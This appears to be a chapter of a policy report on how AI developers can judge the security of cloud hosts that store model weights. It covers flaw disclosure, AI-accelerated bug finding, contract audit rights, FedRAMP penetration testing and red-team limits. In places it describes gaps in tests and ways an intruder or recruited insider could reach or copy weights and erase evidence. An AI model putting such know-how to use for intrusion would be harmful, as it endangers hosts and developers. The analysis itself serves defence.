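- The White House's cyber office should set up a government-backed system for sharing data on cloud flaws, including those below critical, and give priority to weaknesses that several large providers have in common.
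- The United States should agree on disclosure rules with Britain and the European Union, and work cloud flaws into the incident-reporting laws that governments were already writing.

Of these, the data system would help a buyer most, because it could cover flaws that providers now keep to themselves. But a badly designed duty to disclose could discourage providers from looking for flaws, as fines for self-reported flaws can in the US electricity industry. Penalizing providers for hiding flaws, but not for finding them, would reduce that risk.

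### What a buyer can infer from the public record

The number of published flaws is a lower bound on the number that existed. It depends on how many flaws a provider has, how hard people look for them and how many of the findings become public. Suppose one provider has 40 serious flaws, researchers find 30% of them, and all of those become public. Another has 100, researchers find 5%, and 40% of those become public. The first provider has 12 published flaws and the second has 2, although the second has 2.5 times as many serious flaws.

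A host with no published flaws may be very secure, or nobody may have examined it. For a new GPU cloud, the second explanation is more likely. Microsoft's long list of published flaws partly reflects how many people study its products, though two serious failures in the same database service within five years are still concerning.

Providers have data that would be more useful to a buyer. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in a service, and a second team, working independently, finds 15, including 3 that the first team also found. The second team found 15% of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about 15% of all the flaws in the service. That suggests a total of about 100, of which the two teams have found 32. Real teams tend to look in the same places and find the same easy flaws, so the true total would probably be higher.

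Microsoft normally pays only the first person to report a flaw, so it must already track duplicates. A large customer could ask a host what share of its recent reports were duplicates. If nearly every report is new, researchers have probably found only a small part of the flaws that exist.

### How AI has changed the rate of discovery

In April 2026 Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. ProPublica later obtained details of a mid-May meeting of Microsoft's engineers about it. Mythos had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint in April, and even more in the first half of May. A manager described the effort to keep up as "a mad dash".

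These are bugs in document-sharing software, not cross-tenant flaws. They matter here because providers can use the same tools to search the code that separates their customers, and so can attackers who have a copy of that code. Wiz used an AI tool to help find CosmosEscape, a cross-tenant flaw.

The number of fixes in Microsoft's monthly updates has also risen, though unevenly. Computer Weekly's *A tsunami of flaws* gives the previous record as 175, set in October 2025, before Mythos was announced. CrowdStrike's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday* (2026) counted 164 in April and 130 in May. ProPublica reported that the total then passed 200 in June and 600 in July. An analyst quoted by Krebs on Security (2026) attributed April's increase to improving AI in general and warned against crediting Mythos alone.

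Some of the extra reports are not useful. According to the Atlantic Council, open-source maintainers and people who run bounty programmes have complained about poor-quality AI-generated reports. Microsoft can now suspend people who send large numbers of reports that no human has checked.

### Who benefits from faster discovery

There is a good case that faster discovery helps defenders. Microsoft had Mythos before the public did, it has all of its own source code, and each flaw it repairs is gone permanently. Cloud providers can also often repair a service for all customers at once. In August 2026 Google Cloud announced that, without restarting any customer's machine, it had fixed a flaw that might have let an attacker escape from a virtual machine.

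Most of the serious bugs that Mythos had found across Microsoft's popular products were still unpatched in mid-May, according to ProPublica. Microsoft's engineers were working towards 31 May, the date by which they assumed the rest of the world would have similar tools. One engineer took comfort that adversaries lacked the source code, but colleagues replied that parts of it had already leaked. Microsoft later played down the date and said it designs its security assuming that determined attackers may get its code.

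Microsoft was fixing the critical bugs first, then the important ones, then about 300 moderate ones in SharePoint. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency who now advises Anthropic, told ProPublica that Microsoft may be underestimating the danger by working in this order, since an attacker can combine four minor flaws into a serious one. Microsoft answered that it has long taken such combinations into account.

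A provider could repair half its known flaws and be hardly any safer against an attacker who needs only one, because the backlog has to become very small before the attacker's chance of finding a flaw falls much. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding any given flaw, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one is almost 100% with 100 unrepaired flaws, over 99% with 50, and 41% with five.

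If attackers and defenders use similar AI models, they will probably find many of the same flaws. Repairing a flaw then does more good, and delaying the repair does more harm, because the attacker is likely to find the same flaw. The advantage goes to whoever acts on a flaw first, which depends more on how quickly defenders repair flaws than on how quickly they find them.

The largest providers are best placed to benefit, at least for services they wrote themselves and can update centrally. Smaller GPU clouds depend more on fixes from suppliers such as Nvidia, and attackers can study those fixes too.

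## Audit rights in cloud contracts

An audit right is a contract clause that lets a customer inspect a provider or see evidence about its security. It could let an AI developer ask its own questions, whereas a certification covers only what the host and its assessor chose to examine. The standard terms of the large clouds give customers little beyond existing reports. European banks have much stronger rights because the law requires them, and some very large AI customers have negotiated their own.

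### What the standard terms allow

Most of these clauses exist because of privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company that handles personal data for someone else to allow audits, including inspections, and the providers based their terms on that duty.

Google's *Cloud Data Processing Addendum (Customers)* allows an inspection only where privacy law requires one. Otherwise, customers can "audit" Google by reading its certificates and SOC reports. Microsoft (2025) agrees to a further audit if its usual reports cannot reasonably satisfy the customer's audit requirements under privacy or data-security law. AWS (2025) offers less in its terms for the European Sovereign Cloud, a separate cloud run from within the EU. Customers there exercise any right to inspect "by instructing AWS to carry out the audit" that AWS already commissions every year.

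| | AWS (European cloud) | Microsoft (April 2025 terms) | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the audit | An auditor AWS chooses | An independent, accredited firm | The customer or an independent auditor |
| Who pays | AWS | The customer, including for Microsoft's staff time | The customer, and Google may add its own reasonable costs |
| Notice | Written request for the report | Reasonable notice, after agreeing scope, timing and fees | Start date, scope and duration agreed first |
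| Confidentiality | Non-disclosure agreement | Reasonable confidentiality procedures | Controls agreed first |

An AWS customer can ask for a different kind of audit and, if AWS refuses, can terminate the agreement under its terms. The software company itemis criticized an older version of AWS's general terms because it also gave preference to AWS's own audits. AWS refers customers to its SOC reports for information on the physical security of its data centres.

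These clauses fit model weights badly because weights are not obviously personal data. A developer could argue that they are, since models can memorize parts of their training data, but it would have to win that argument before it could inspect anything. It may do better relying on users' prompts, which often contain personal data and pass through the same machines as the weights. Even then, the host could try to limit the inspection to privacy issues.

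Microsoft's clause gives the auditor the broadest rights once an audit begins. Microsoft must make the relevant systems, buildings and documents available, including those of its subcontractors, and promptly correct any material non-compliance the auditor finds. The auditor cannot see other customers' data or any system not involved in the service, which could exclude an old test environment like the one Midnight Blizzard used to get into Microsoft's email. Terms for individual products can narrow the right further. For example, for a tool that scans data in other companies' clouds, Microsoft excludes those companies' data centres from its audit commitments.

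Google can reject a customer's auditor if that auditor competes with Google. The customer must then appoint another or do the audit itself, so a customer that is a rival AI developer could apparently still send its own staff.

By accepting the terms, Google's customers also agree that its security measures provide "a level of security appropriate to the risk" to their data. Microsoft's customers agree to something similar about personal data. A developer storing weights that a foreign intelligence service wants should try to have such a statement removed or narrowed before signing.

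### What EU law gives banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. If a bank uses a cloud for a critical or important function, its contract must give the bank, an auditor it appoints and its regulator unrestricted rights to access, inspect and audit the provider. All three can also copy important documents on site. The provider must cooperate and cannot use other contract terms to obstruct the audit.

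DORA also requires the contract to state whether the provider may subcontract a critical service and on what conditions. Detailed EU rules require those subcontractors to grant the same audit rights. The contract must also provide a transition period in which the provider keeps the service running while the bank moves elsewhere.

Other customers in Europe have a weaker exit right under the EU Data Act. The *EU Data Act Addendum* of CoreWeave, one of the largest GPU clouds, lets eligible customers leave with two months' notice, but they still owe all the fees under their active orders. A developer with a multi-year order would gain little except the ability to move its weights.

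A bank may use certifications as part of its checks, but for critical services it is not allowed to rely on them alone over time. EU supervisors can also inspect the providers they designate as critical. They designated 19 in November 2025, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

AI developers generally do not have these audit rights, because they are not financial firms. DORA could still reach their hosts if a bank uses a developer's model for a critical function, since the host may be a subcontractor in the bank's supply chain. The bank's inspectors would focus on the service the bank uses, which might run in a different building from the developer's most valuable unreleased model.

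### Pooled audits

A bank that inspected every cloud provider it used would need many specialist auditors, and a provider with hundreds of bank customers would have to answer the same questions hundreds of times. DORA's detailed rules therefore allow pooled audits, in which several customers send one team and share the results. European banks and insurers do this through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, which has audited AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft.

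The group bases its questions on the Cloud Controls Matrix, a public list of controls from the Cloud Security Alliance. The list covers areas such as access rights, encryption keys, logging, data-centre security and suppliers, so it overlaps heavily with SOC 2 and ISO 27001. The main difference from SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits is that the customers choose the auditors and can follow up on unsatisfactory answers. An auditor working for 40 banks also has less reason to please the host than one the host pays.

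The providers have announced that audits took place, but no detailed findings appear to be public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the audit teams found serious weaknesses that the certifications had missed. Comparing the audit findings with the certifications would provide some of the best available evidence on what certifications are worth.

AI developers could set up a similar group, since several of them rent from the same hosts. Competition between them need not prevent this, because the banks also compete with each other. The group could also ask about matters that interest banks less, such as how the host protects the firmware of its GPU servers.

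### The Defense Department's unread reports

Audit rights are useful only if someone exercises them. The US Defense Department Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Compliance with Security Requirements* (2023) examined five military systems that ran on three commercial cloud services. All three services had the right FedRAMP and Defense Department authorizations. The official responsible for each system was also supposed to read the supporting documents, such as the assessor's annual report, the list of unfixed weaknesses and the monthly monitoring reports.

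None of the five officials could show that they had reviewed everything required. The Army official did not know about the requirement and thought the authorizations had already dealt with the risks. The Navy official relied on scans of the Navy's own system, which would not reveal weaknesses in the underlying cloud, and one of the two Air Force officials did much the same. The other Air Force official said they had reviewed the risks before the first approval, but had no evidence of this and did not read the later monitoring documents. The Marine Corps official never asked for the documents.

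The unread documents listed significant weaknesses that the providers had not fixed. Some could have let an attacker bypass login checks or gain extra privileges. An official who knew about these weaknesses could have added protections or asked the provider to add them.

Two of the five contracts also lacked required clauses, including one that obliged the provider to report cyber incidents. The Army's contract lost them when it moved between agencies, and the Air Force's predated the department's cloud security guide. Contracting staff added the clauses after the auditors pointed out the omissions.

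Defence officials disputed parts of the audit. According to The Stack, the agency that authorizes clouds for the department worried that the recommendations could force officials to reassess services that had already passed, contrary to its policy of "do once – reuse many". It also argued that not every unpatched flaw increases the risk, because a provider can reduce the danger in other ways. The Inspector General replied that the providers had missed the required repair deadlines. The department's guide asks officials only to read the assessment results and consider what they mean for their own systems. It does not ask them to repeat the assessment.

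Five systems are a small sample, and the auditors did not choose them at random. But the officials could get the documents at no extra cost and had a duty to read them. A developer that negotiates for monthly reports should also decide which of its engineers will read them, and who can stop a deployment because of what they contain.

### Terms a large AI developer could negotiate

Very large customers can ask for more than the standard terms. CoreWeave publishes some evidence of what they get, because US securities rules require companies to file important contracts. Companies can black out sensitive passages. OpenAI is one such customer, with orders worth up to about $22.4 billion by September 2025, according to CoreWeave (2025). Smaller customers can start with CoreWeave's *Trust Center*, a website that offers certifications and audit results for security reviews.

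CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI recognizes OpenAI's right to probe and try to break into CoreWeave's systems, "whether by passive or intrusive techniques". OpenAI can therefore test the host's own systems as well as the machines it rents. It must take reasonable care not to cause a security incident and must promptly give CoreWeave the results. Most results are CoreWeave's confidential information, so other customers may never hear of them.

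The same agreement requires CoreWeave to meet industry standards such as SOC 2 and ISO, along with a list in an attachment. OpenAI can request stricter security as a new feature, which CoreWeave must provide unless this is technologically or commercially impracticable. OpenAI pays the cost plus a margin. By contrast, under CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta, CoreWeave "may choose" whether to provide new features.

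OpenAI is responsible for securing its own environment and data, except where CoreWeave or a subcontractor causes an incident by breaching the agreed standards. A host that has followed those standards may therefore not be in breach even if a state attacker gets past it. A developer that wants protection against states has to have stronger measures included in the standards.

A developer can also improve the terms on incident notice. Google, Microsoft and AWS all promise notice without undue delay once they know of a breach, and PPC Land's *Microsoft's DPA update cuts AI subprocessor notice to 30 days* (2026) reports a 72-hour limit in Microsoft's newer terms. Meta's agreement sets a fixed maximum, but the number is blacked out in the filing. OpenAI's definition of an incident includes unauthorized access to subcontractors' facilities associated with its confidential information. That could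 cover a break-in at a rented data centre even if nobody can show that the intruder took anything.

Meta also negotiated a term that generally bars CoreWeave from telling outsiders about an incident involving Meta's information without Meta's approval, unless data-protection law requires it. This protects Meta, but another customer on the same systems might not get an early warning. A developer should ask for notice of any intrusion into shared management systems, regardless of whose data the intruder reached, and ask whether the host has agreed to keep incidents confidential for other customers.

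Standard terms already give customers some information about subcontractors. AWS promises 30 days' notice of new ones in its European cloud, and CoreWeave's *Data Processing Agreement* provides for a public list and notice of additions. According to PPC Land, Microsoft has had to give only 30 days' notice, down from six months, of new subcontractors that support AI functions since May 2026, but customers can switch off the use of these subcontractors until at least six months after the notice. A customer that still objects can terminate the service.

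These lists cover companies that process customers' data, so they may omit a landlord that employs the guards or a firm that repairs the cooling system. The developer should ask for the name of every company whose staff can enter the rooms that hold its machines, and for the right to refuse any new company.

The contract should also specify who may work on the machines. AWS guarantees that everyone who operates its European cloud services is employed by an EU company, is an EU citizen or resident, and is in the EU while working. A developer could ask for a similar promise that no staff in countries it considers dangerous will work on the machines it uses. When Microsoft's engineers in China worked on Defense Department systems, the department did not have effective control over who did the work.

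CoreWeave agreed not to access OpenAI's data except where the law requires it, and normally only after written notice. To check such a promise, the developer needs logs of every time the host's staff access its machines, including through the remote repair controllers. It can then compare each entry with a notice or repair ticket and question any that do not match. The host should send the logs immediately to a system that its own administrators cannot change, because an intruder with administrator powers could otherwise delete the evidence.

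### The case against inspections by every customer

Hosts have good reasons to limit inspections. If a cloud host had 5,000 business customers and each sent a team for three days a year, about 41 teams would be in its buildings on an average day. Staff would have to escort them all, and each visitor could plant a device or notice a poorly guarded door. An intelligence service could also set up a company, rent machines and demand an inspection.

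Pooling deals with much of this. If the same customers formed groups of 50, there would be 100 visits a year, usually with no more than one team on site at a time. The host could also vet the inspectors and keep them away from other customers' equipment. DORA lets a bank and its provider agree on other forms of assurance if an audit would affect other customers' rights. A site built for one AI developer may have no other customers to endanger, although it may still use management systems that serve the whole cloud.

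A second objection is that audit reports reveal defences. A report that lists unfixed weaknesses is valuable to an attacker, who may find it easier to steal the report from a customer than from the host. Knowing which events trigger an alert could help an intruder avoid detection. The host can reduce this risk by showing the most sensitive material only on its premises and letting inspectors take away their conclusions but no copies. This makes it harder for the developer to check the inspectors' work later, but it is a reasonable compromise for alert rules and network maps.

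The cost of inspections is a weaker objection when the host has a multibillion-dollar customer. Even an inspection that cost $2 million a year would add only 0.2% to a contract worth $1 billion a year.

### What full access would still miss

Audit rights let a customer inspect only the documents that a host has. FedRAMP spent years asking Microsoft for diagrams of GCC High and never got the detail it wanted. A contract can make a missing diagram a breach, but the host cannot produce an accurate one if its engineers do not understand the whole system.

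Inspectors also have to sample, so they would probably miss a single server with altered firmware among thousands. Even if they examined it, they might not notice the change, because altered firmware can report that it is genuine. Similarly, an engineer whom an intelligence service recruited last month may have a spotless personnel file.

An auditor with access to every log may still be unable to tell whether an intruder is present. Microsoft had full access to its own systems and could not establish how Storm-0558 got the key it used, and an outside team with two weeks on site would be unlikely to do better.

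An inspector can read the host's alert rules and ask night-shift staff how they would respond to an alert, but only a live exercise can test whether they would respond that way.

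## Penetration testing and red-teaming of hosting providers

A live exercise can show whether a host's defences withstand an attack. In a penetration test, authorized testers try to break into a defined system within a set time and by agreed methods, and the host's security staff usually know about it. A red team imitates a particular attacker, usually without warning the defenders, so the exercise also tests whether they notice the attack. FedRAMP requires a penetration test. A red team exercise can imitate a state attacker more closely than a penetration test can, but it also has limits.

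### The test FedRAMP requires

FedRAMP's penetration testing guidance (2022) requires testers to try six attack routes, except any that do not apply to the service or that a government official approves leaving out.

| Attack route | What the testers do |
|---|---|
| Outsider to the provider's staff | Send phishing emails to administrators and to managers who could influence them |
| Internet to the service | Attack the addresses exposed to the internet, with firewalls and similar defences bypassed |
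| Customer to the provider's management systems | Start from the most powerful account a customer can have |
| One customer to another | Try to cross between two full customer accounts set up for the test |
| Mobile app to the service | Attack through the provider's app, if it has one |
| Software on customers' machines to the service | Attack through programs the provider supplies, such as browser extensions |

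An outside assessor carries out the test, and the team's leader must hold a recognized credential in penetration testing. The first test must take place no more than six months before the assessor submits its report, and the provider must repeat it at least every 12 months. The provider pays for the whole assessment, including the test.

Several of these rules make the test harder to pass. Testers attack the live service, because development copies are rarely identical to it. They must also report any weaknesses that an attacker could combine, and an assessor who checks controls one at a time may miss such combinations. In the attack from one customer to another, testers look for the kind of flaw that Wiz found in Cosmos DB. If a provider refuses to allow one of the attack routes, the assessor can record the refusal as a high-risk finding.

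FedRAMP's phishing test is much gentler than a real attack. The testers and the provider agree beforehand on the emails' false story. The provider lets the emails through its filters unmarked because, FedRAMP explains, the aim is to test the users rather than the email security. Anyone who falls for an email should immediately see a page explaining the trick. The testers count the clicks and the passwords entered, and later destroy the passwords. The results therefore do not show whether the security team would notice an intruder logging in with a stolen password.

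An earlier version of the guidance also had testers start inside the provider's corporate network and try to reach the systems that run the cloud. The 2022 version dropped this test. According to Coalfire, which carries out these assessments, the simulated attack "was always a challenge to coordinate". The test was close to what state attackers have done. Storm-0558 was inside Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, and Midnight Blizzard used stolen corporate email to reach some of Microsoft's internal systems.

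FedRAMP still tells assessors to consider a breach of the corporate network, including by foreign adversaries who then move into the cloud. For providers that rent out computing infrastructure, it also tells them to assess the connections between the corporate network and the cloud. An assessor can propose extra tests on this basis. If the provider objects, a government official can insist on them, but the dispute may delay authorization.

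The guidance leaves other gaps. If a service runs on another company's cloud that already has a FedRAMP authorization, testers normally don't have to test that cloud again. This avoids duplicate work, but it means the service's test report gives no new evidence about the underlying machines. Test plans are also supposed to keep testers from exploiting the provider's relationships with its customers and suppliers. FedRAMP relies on the ordinary controls to cover those relationships, although Russian hackers reached their victims in 2020 through a supplier, SolarWinds.

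The guidance does not set a minimum length for the test. It encourages providers to tell FedRAMP about any proposed exercise that seems "too severe" for their service. A provider may have a good reason to object, for example if the test could interrupt a hospital's systems, but the guidance does not encourage assessors to report tests that seem too easy.

### What customers may test themselves

AWS, Microsoft and Google generally let customers run penetration tests on their own machines and applications without asking first, as long as the tests do not disrupt the service or affect other customers. The providers normally forbid testing of their own infrastructure, although Microsoft lets researchers attempt container escapes.

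Such a test can show an AI developer whether it has left a storage folder open or given an engineer too many permissions, but not whether an intruder in the host's management systems could copy the developer's disks. A developer with enough bargaining power can negotiate a wider right to test, as OpenAI did with CoreWeave.

### The Defense Department and its cloud providers

The US Defense Department has far more bargaining power than most customers, yet it too signed contracts that did not allow it to independently assess the infrastructure that cloud companies owned. *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*, a fiscal 2022 chapter by the department's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), reported this restriction and said that the department was moving critical missions and classified data into commercial clouds. DOT&E's office is independent and reports to Congress on whether military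 systems work under realistic conditions.

DOT&E recommended that the department renegotiate these contracts and include the right to realistic, independent tests in future ones. It was also working with Amazon Web Services on plans to assess the company's infrastructure and on joint events for defenders from both organizations. Such events can help both sides respond to an attack, but they depend on the provider's cooperation.

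Congress directed the Department of Defense to test the security of commercial clouds that hold its classified data in section 1553 of the defence act for fiscal 2023, according to *Digital Modernization Strategy (DMS)*, a chapter of DOT&E's report for fiscal 2024.

The Joint Interoperability Test Command, one of the department's own test organizations, ran the first such test between April and June 2024. It examined the cloud infrastructure behind DoD365-Sec, a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for the department's secret network. DOT&E approved the plan and watched the test. The programme's managers had cancelled a separate, broader assessment because they decided not to test the service before deploying it.

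DOT&E issued its findings in a classified report in December 2024, so the public does not know whether the testers got in. DOT&E's public account also does not make clear how much of Microsoft's own infrastructure they were allowed to attack.

In August 2025, the same command then assessed the version of DoD365 for Impact Level 5, the department's level for more sensitive unclassified information. DOT&E did not have enough staff to observe this test and planned to review the command's report instead, according to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). A reviewer who was not there can check the report's conclusions against its evidence, but can less easily tell whether the testers skipped something or stopped early.

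The office also changed its recommendations. Its fiscal 2024 report listed five for the department's information technology, including comprehensive testing of secure clouds under section 1553. The 2026 report repeats the other four but omits that one without explaining why. One of the four calls for realistic security tests of all the department's modernization programmes, so DOT&E has not dropped the idea of testing clouds. There is good reason to keep testing them because, according to the same report, the department's growing use of the cloud has concentrated the cyber risks of several missions on shared infrastructure.

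The main lesson for an AI developer is that the right to test a host has to come from the contract. The department discovered the restriction after it had moved important work into commercial clouds, and the first test under the new law came about a year and a half after Congress passed it. The law also covers only the government's classified data. It gives a developer that rents machines in a host's commercial region no right to test them and no access to the results of the government's tests.

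### A covert exercise at a federal agency

The US cybersecurity agency CISA runs red team exercises called SILENTSHIELD, which begin with a long, covert simulation of a state attack. In July 2024 it published an account of an exercise against an unnamed federal civilian agency. The exercise targeted the agency's own network rather than a cloud host, but it shows what a red team can find that an inspection cannot.

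In early 2023 the team got into a web server through a known flaw that the agency had not patched. The team told its contacts at the agency about the flaw, but the agency took more than two weeks to install the available fix, and code for exploiting the flaw became public in that time. The agency also failed to investigate the affected servers thoroughly, so it missed signs that the team was already inside.

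The team took over that part of the network but lacked the passwords to move from there into the agency's Windows systems. It got into those separately by phishing. It then found poorly protected administrator credentials and used them to take control of the whole Windows network. From there it reached an outside organization whose systems trusted the agency's. The defenders did not detect the team during the covert phase. Afterwards, the team worked with them to fix the weaknesses it had found.

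An assessor could have found the missing patch and perhaps the exposed credentials, but would have had to guess how the defenders would react to an intruder. CISA observed that they did not react at all. The tested agency's response to the patch warning is also useful evidence, because the agency patched the flaw without checking whether anyone had exploited it.

### Threat-led tests of European banks

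Financial regulators require some firms to undergo exercises like this regularly. The Bank of England launched its scheme, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Both are "threat-led", meaning specialists first study who is likely to attack the bank and how, and the red team then imitates those attackers on the bank's live systems. Only a small group at the bank knows about the test.

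DORA, the EU law that gives banks their audit rights, requires selected financial firms to undergo a threat-led test at least every three years. The active attack must last at least 12 weeks. If the red team gets stuck, the bank's small group can help, for example by providing an ordinary user's login, so that the team can spend the remaining time testing the inner defences. Afterwards, the attackers and defenders review the attack together.

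These tests can include a bank's cloud provider when the provider supports an important service. A test on shared systems could harm the provider's other customers, so DORA lets the provider itself hire outside testers for a pooled test on behalf of several banks, directed by one of them. AI developers that share a host could propose the same arrangement. Their specialists would start with different questions, such as which intelligence services want the weights and whether those services have recruited data-centre staff before.

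The detailed results of each test stay confidential, which protects the bank but prevents outsiders from seeing how a cloud provider performed. A developer learns little from hearing that its host took part in a bank's test unless the host shares the findings.

### What testers cannot imitate

Red teams have much less time than state attackers. According to the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), ordinary military exercises and tests last one or two weeks. The office therefore also runs longer operations, in which red teams stay on military networks to scout quietly and look for subtler weaknesses. It ran six of these operations in fiscal 2025.

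Suppose a skilled team needs 20 weeks on average to find a way into a particular host, and its chance of success is the same every week. It would have about a 10% chance of getting in during a two-week test, 45% in 12 weeks, and 93% in a year. The host would therefore pass most two-week tests, even though a team that kept trying for a year would very likely get in.

The difference in labour is even larger. Five testers working for 12 weeks put in 60 person-weeks, just over 1% of the labour in a standard OC4 operation.

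Testers also lack some of a state's skills and tools. DOT&E described a large gap between advanced attackers and the Defense Department's red teams, which had limited tools and too few of the most skilled operators. Many experienced people had left for better-paid jobs in industry. Intelligence agencies also classified what they knew about foreign attackers so highly that the red teams could not fully imitate those attackers. A private testing firm may pay better than the military, but it will usually know even less about a foreign service's secret methods.

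The rules of an exercise limit the testers further. In most of the military exercises, the simulated attacks were much weaker than an advanced attacker's would be. Commanders seldom allowed effects that would put their staff under real pressure, and they put training goals ahead of realism. A cloud host faces a similar conflict because the exercise must not interrupt its customers' work. The host may put its most fragile systems off limits, even though an attacker would have no reason to avoid them.

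Lawful testers cannot bribe a technician or threaten an engineer's family, but they can break into a building if its owner agrees. In fiscal 2025, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, sponsored nine missions in which teams tested the physical security of military facilities. At several facilities they found weaknesses that would let an intruder get from the building into its computer systems. A host could authorize the same test at its data centre, though it would also need the landlord's permission if it rents the building.

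The host can also imitate a recruited insider by giving a tester a real technician's login and badge. The test shows how much damage such an insider could do and whether anyone would notice, but not how hard it would be for an intelligence service to recruit one.

A state can also save up previously unknown software flaws for an important target, while a testing firm may not have one for the host's software when the exercise begins. The host can partly make up for this by running a harmless program on one of its machines, as though an attacker had used such a flaw to put it there. The testers then try to reach the weights from that machine. If they fail, that is evidence that one flaw would not be enough, but it does not show how many such flaws the software contains.

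Some test rules help the testers. Under FedRAMP's guidance, testers start with powerful customer accounts and are let through firewalls that an outside attacker would have to defeat. A good test can therefore examine the inner defences more thoroughly than a state attacker could in the same few weeks.

### What a break-in or a clean result shows

A successful break-in proves that at least one route was open on that date. If a small team broke in within two weeks without help, the host should assume that a state could too. If the testers started with a technician's login, the result shows only that the inner defences failed, and the outer ones might still have stopped most attackers.

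The host should close the route the testers used, then look for similar weaknesses and their cause. If the testers got in with an administrator's password from a shared file, for example, the host should look for passwords in other files and find out why its staff put them there. It also has to check whether a real attacker had already used the route, which the agency in CISA's exercise failed to do. A developer can ask the host to let the same team return later and try variations of the attack.

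A red team's failure to break in is harder to interpret. In fiscal 2022, red teams failed to break into or move around the headquarters networks of at least two US military commands, even after getting some initial access. DOT&E took this as a sign that the commands had hardened those networks. But it concluded only that network defences across the department had improved against low- and mid-level threats, and said it had little data on whether the forces could keep working under attack from an advanced adversary.

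A clean result should reassure a developer more when the same test would catch most weak hosts. Suppose, as before, that only 5% of hosts can resist a top state attacker, and that testers never break into those hosts. If testers break into 20% of the others in a short test, a host that passes has about a 6% chance of being able to resist such an attacker. If they break into 90% of the others in a much harder test, the chance is about 34%. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a host's claim that it passed a penetration test means little unless the host also describes the test.

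A host can learn more from an exercise in which the testers get in and the defenders catch them than from one in which the testers never get in, because the first shows how quickly the defenders react. If the defenders take two days to remove the testers, the developer can compare that with the time an attacker would need to copy the weights. Even a slow, inconspicuous transfer can move about a terabyte a day, so two days might be too long. Measuring the defenders' reaction time is a good reason to give testers some access if they haven't got in on their own after a reasonable time.

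This measurement means little if the defenders know about the exercise. If they expect an attack in a certain week, they will probably watch their alerts more closely than usual.

### The proposal to calibrate tests to top attackers

Testing firms can currently use the term "red team" for exercises that vary widely in difficulty. Gekker and colleagues therefore included a proposal to standardise specifications for the most demanding kind of red-teaming in their 2026 survey of leaders and experts in AI security. Testers would calibrate their attacks to specific adversaries and target both AI systems and their supporting infrastructure, which would include a host's data centres.

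The participants ranked the proposal second for cost-effectiveness, behind an online hub for security resources, but did not include it among their ten most important priorities. They may have seen it as fairly cheap but less valuable than measures such as better sharing of information about incidents.

Irregular, which employs some of the authors, sells both red-teaming and audits, so the conflict of interest they disclosed applies to this recommendation too. Its researchers also helped design the interviews and workshop behind the rankings, so the conflict could have affected the rankings as well as the wording of the proposal. RAND's independent review covered the method, which makes the rankings more credible. But the participants' enthusiasm is weak evidence that such tests would work, and nobody appears to have published a comparison of calibrated and ordinary tests of AI hosts.

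The case for a specification depends little on the ranking, because a buyer has no other simple way to compare two red team reports. A useful specification would have to include at least the number of person-weeks the testers spent, which systems were off limits, what help the testers received, whether the defenders knew about the test, and which attacker it was meant to represent. Without this last detail, a host could present a test designed for ordinary criminals as evidence that it can resist a state.

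Calibration would not require a state's budget, because a team that starts with a working login and a foothold on one machine can skip the months an intelligence service might spend getting that far. The testers would still have to guess how a state would use that access, since the best foreign methods are secret, and the guess would probably be least accurate for OC5 operations. Government specialists who know those methods could help write the scenarios, even if they could not tell the host where the ideas came from.

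For the largest customers, cost should be no more of an obstacle than it is with inspections. Even a test with the budget of a whole OC4 operation would add only 1% to a contract worth $1 billion a year. The developer could pay for the test and choose the testers, which would keep the host from hiring a lenient firm. A small AI company could not afford this alone, but it could join a pooled test or ask the host for the results of a larger customer's test. The larger customer would have to agree to this in advance, since the findings are likely to be confidential.

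## What governments and AI developers require of hosts

A government can impose conditions on a host that few private customers could obtain, because it can withhold chips, refuse contracts and send its own inspectors. In January 2025 the US government wrote detailed security conditions for data centres abroad that would store advanced American models. Four months later it announced that it was withdrawing them, and it never enforced them, but they are still a useful source of contract terms. Its later decisions about foreign data centres have depended more on who owns them and who rents their chips.

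### How the diffusion rule relied on FedRAMP High

The conditions were part of what became known as the AI diffusion rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, expected developers to need copies of their models abroad to serve foreign customers well. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS said it wanted the weights of the most advanced US models to be stored outside the country "only under stringent security conditions". The rule covered only models whose developers kept the weights private.

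A company could apply to become a "validated end user", a status that let its data centres receive advanced chips through a simpler process. In return, it had to accept the conditions in BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*. It could store the most advanced model weights in a listed group of allied countries. Elsewhere, the facility needed an owner or operator headquartered in one of those countries and had to meet the main security requirements. The rule barred storing them in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

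To meet the security requirements, a data centre had to follow NIST SP 800-53 in a way consistent with FedRAMP High, along with nine controls that BIS named. Every year, an assessor recognized by FedRAMP had to attest that it did, and the host had to make the attestation available to BIS. The assessor had to have already taken a cloud provider through FedRAMP High.

BIS also set the sensitivity rating for the weights, which FedRAMP leaves to the developer. Hosts had to treat advanced weights, and the proprietary techniques used to train them, as High for confidentiality, integrity and availability, so they could not justify weaker controls with a lower rating.

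The host did not need its own FedRAMP authorization, so a GPU cloud with no government customers could have qualified through an assessor's attestation. This would have suited newer hosts, but it left out FedRAMP's own reviewers, who had questioned the assessor's work on GCC High. BIS had the right to audit the host's records and facilities, which could have exposed a weak assessment if BIS had enough qualified staff.

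One of the nine extra controls, CA-8(3) in NIST's catalogue, was facility penetration testing, in which testers try to get past a building's physical defences. None of the six attack routes in FedRAMP's own testing guidance covers this. Other conditions banned windows in the server area and required either a round-the-clock guard patrol or a perimeter alarm system with a 15-minute response time. An intruder already inside could remove a drive in much less than 15 minutes, so the locks on the inner rooms and cages would still have mattered.

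### Separate machines and limits on output

Some conditions dealt directly with the copying of weights, including a requirement that the host keep the most advanced weights on devices that no other organization used. This would have kept other customers from using the Nvidia container flaws to reach the weights, but would have done little about a flaw in a shared login system such as Entra ID.

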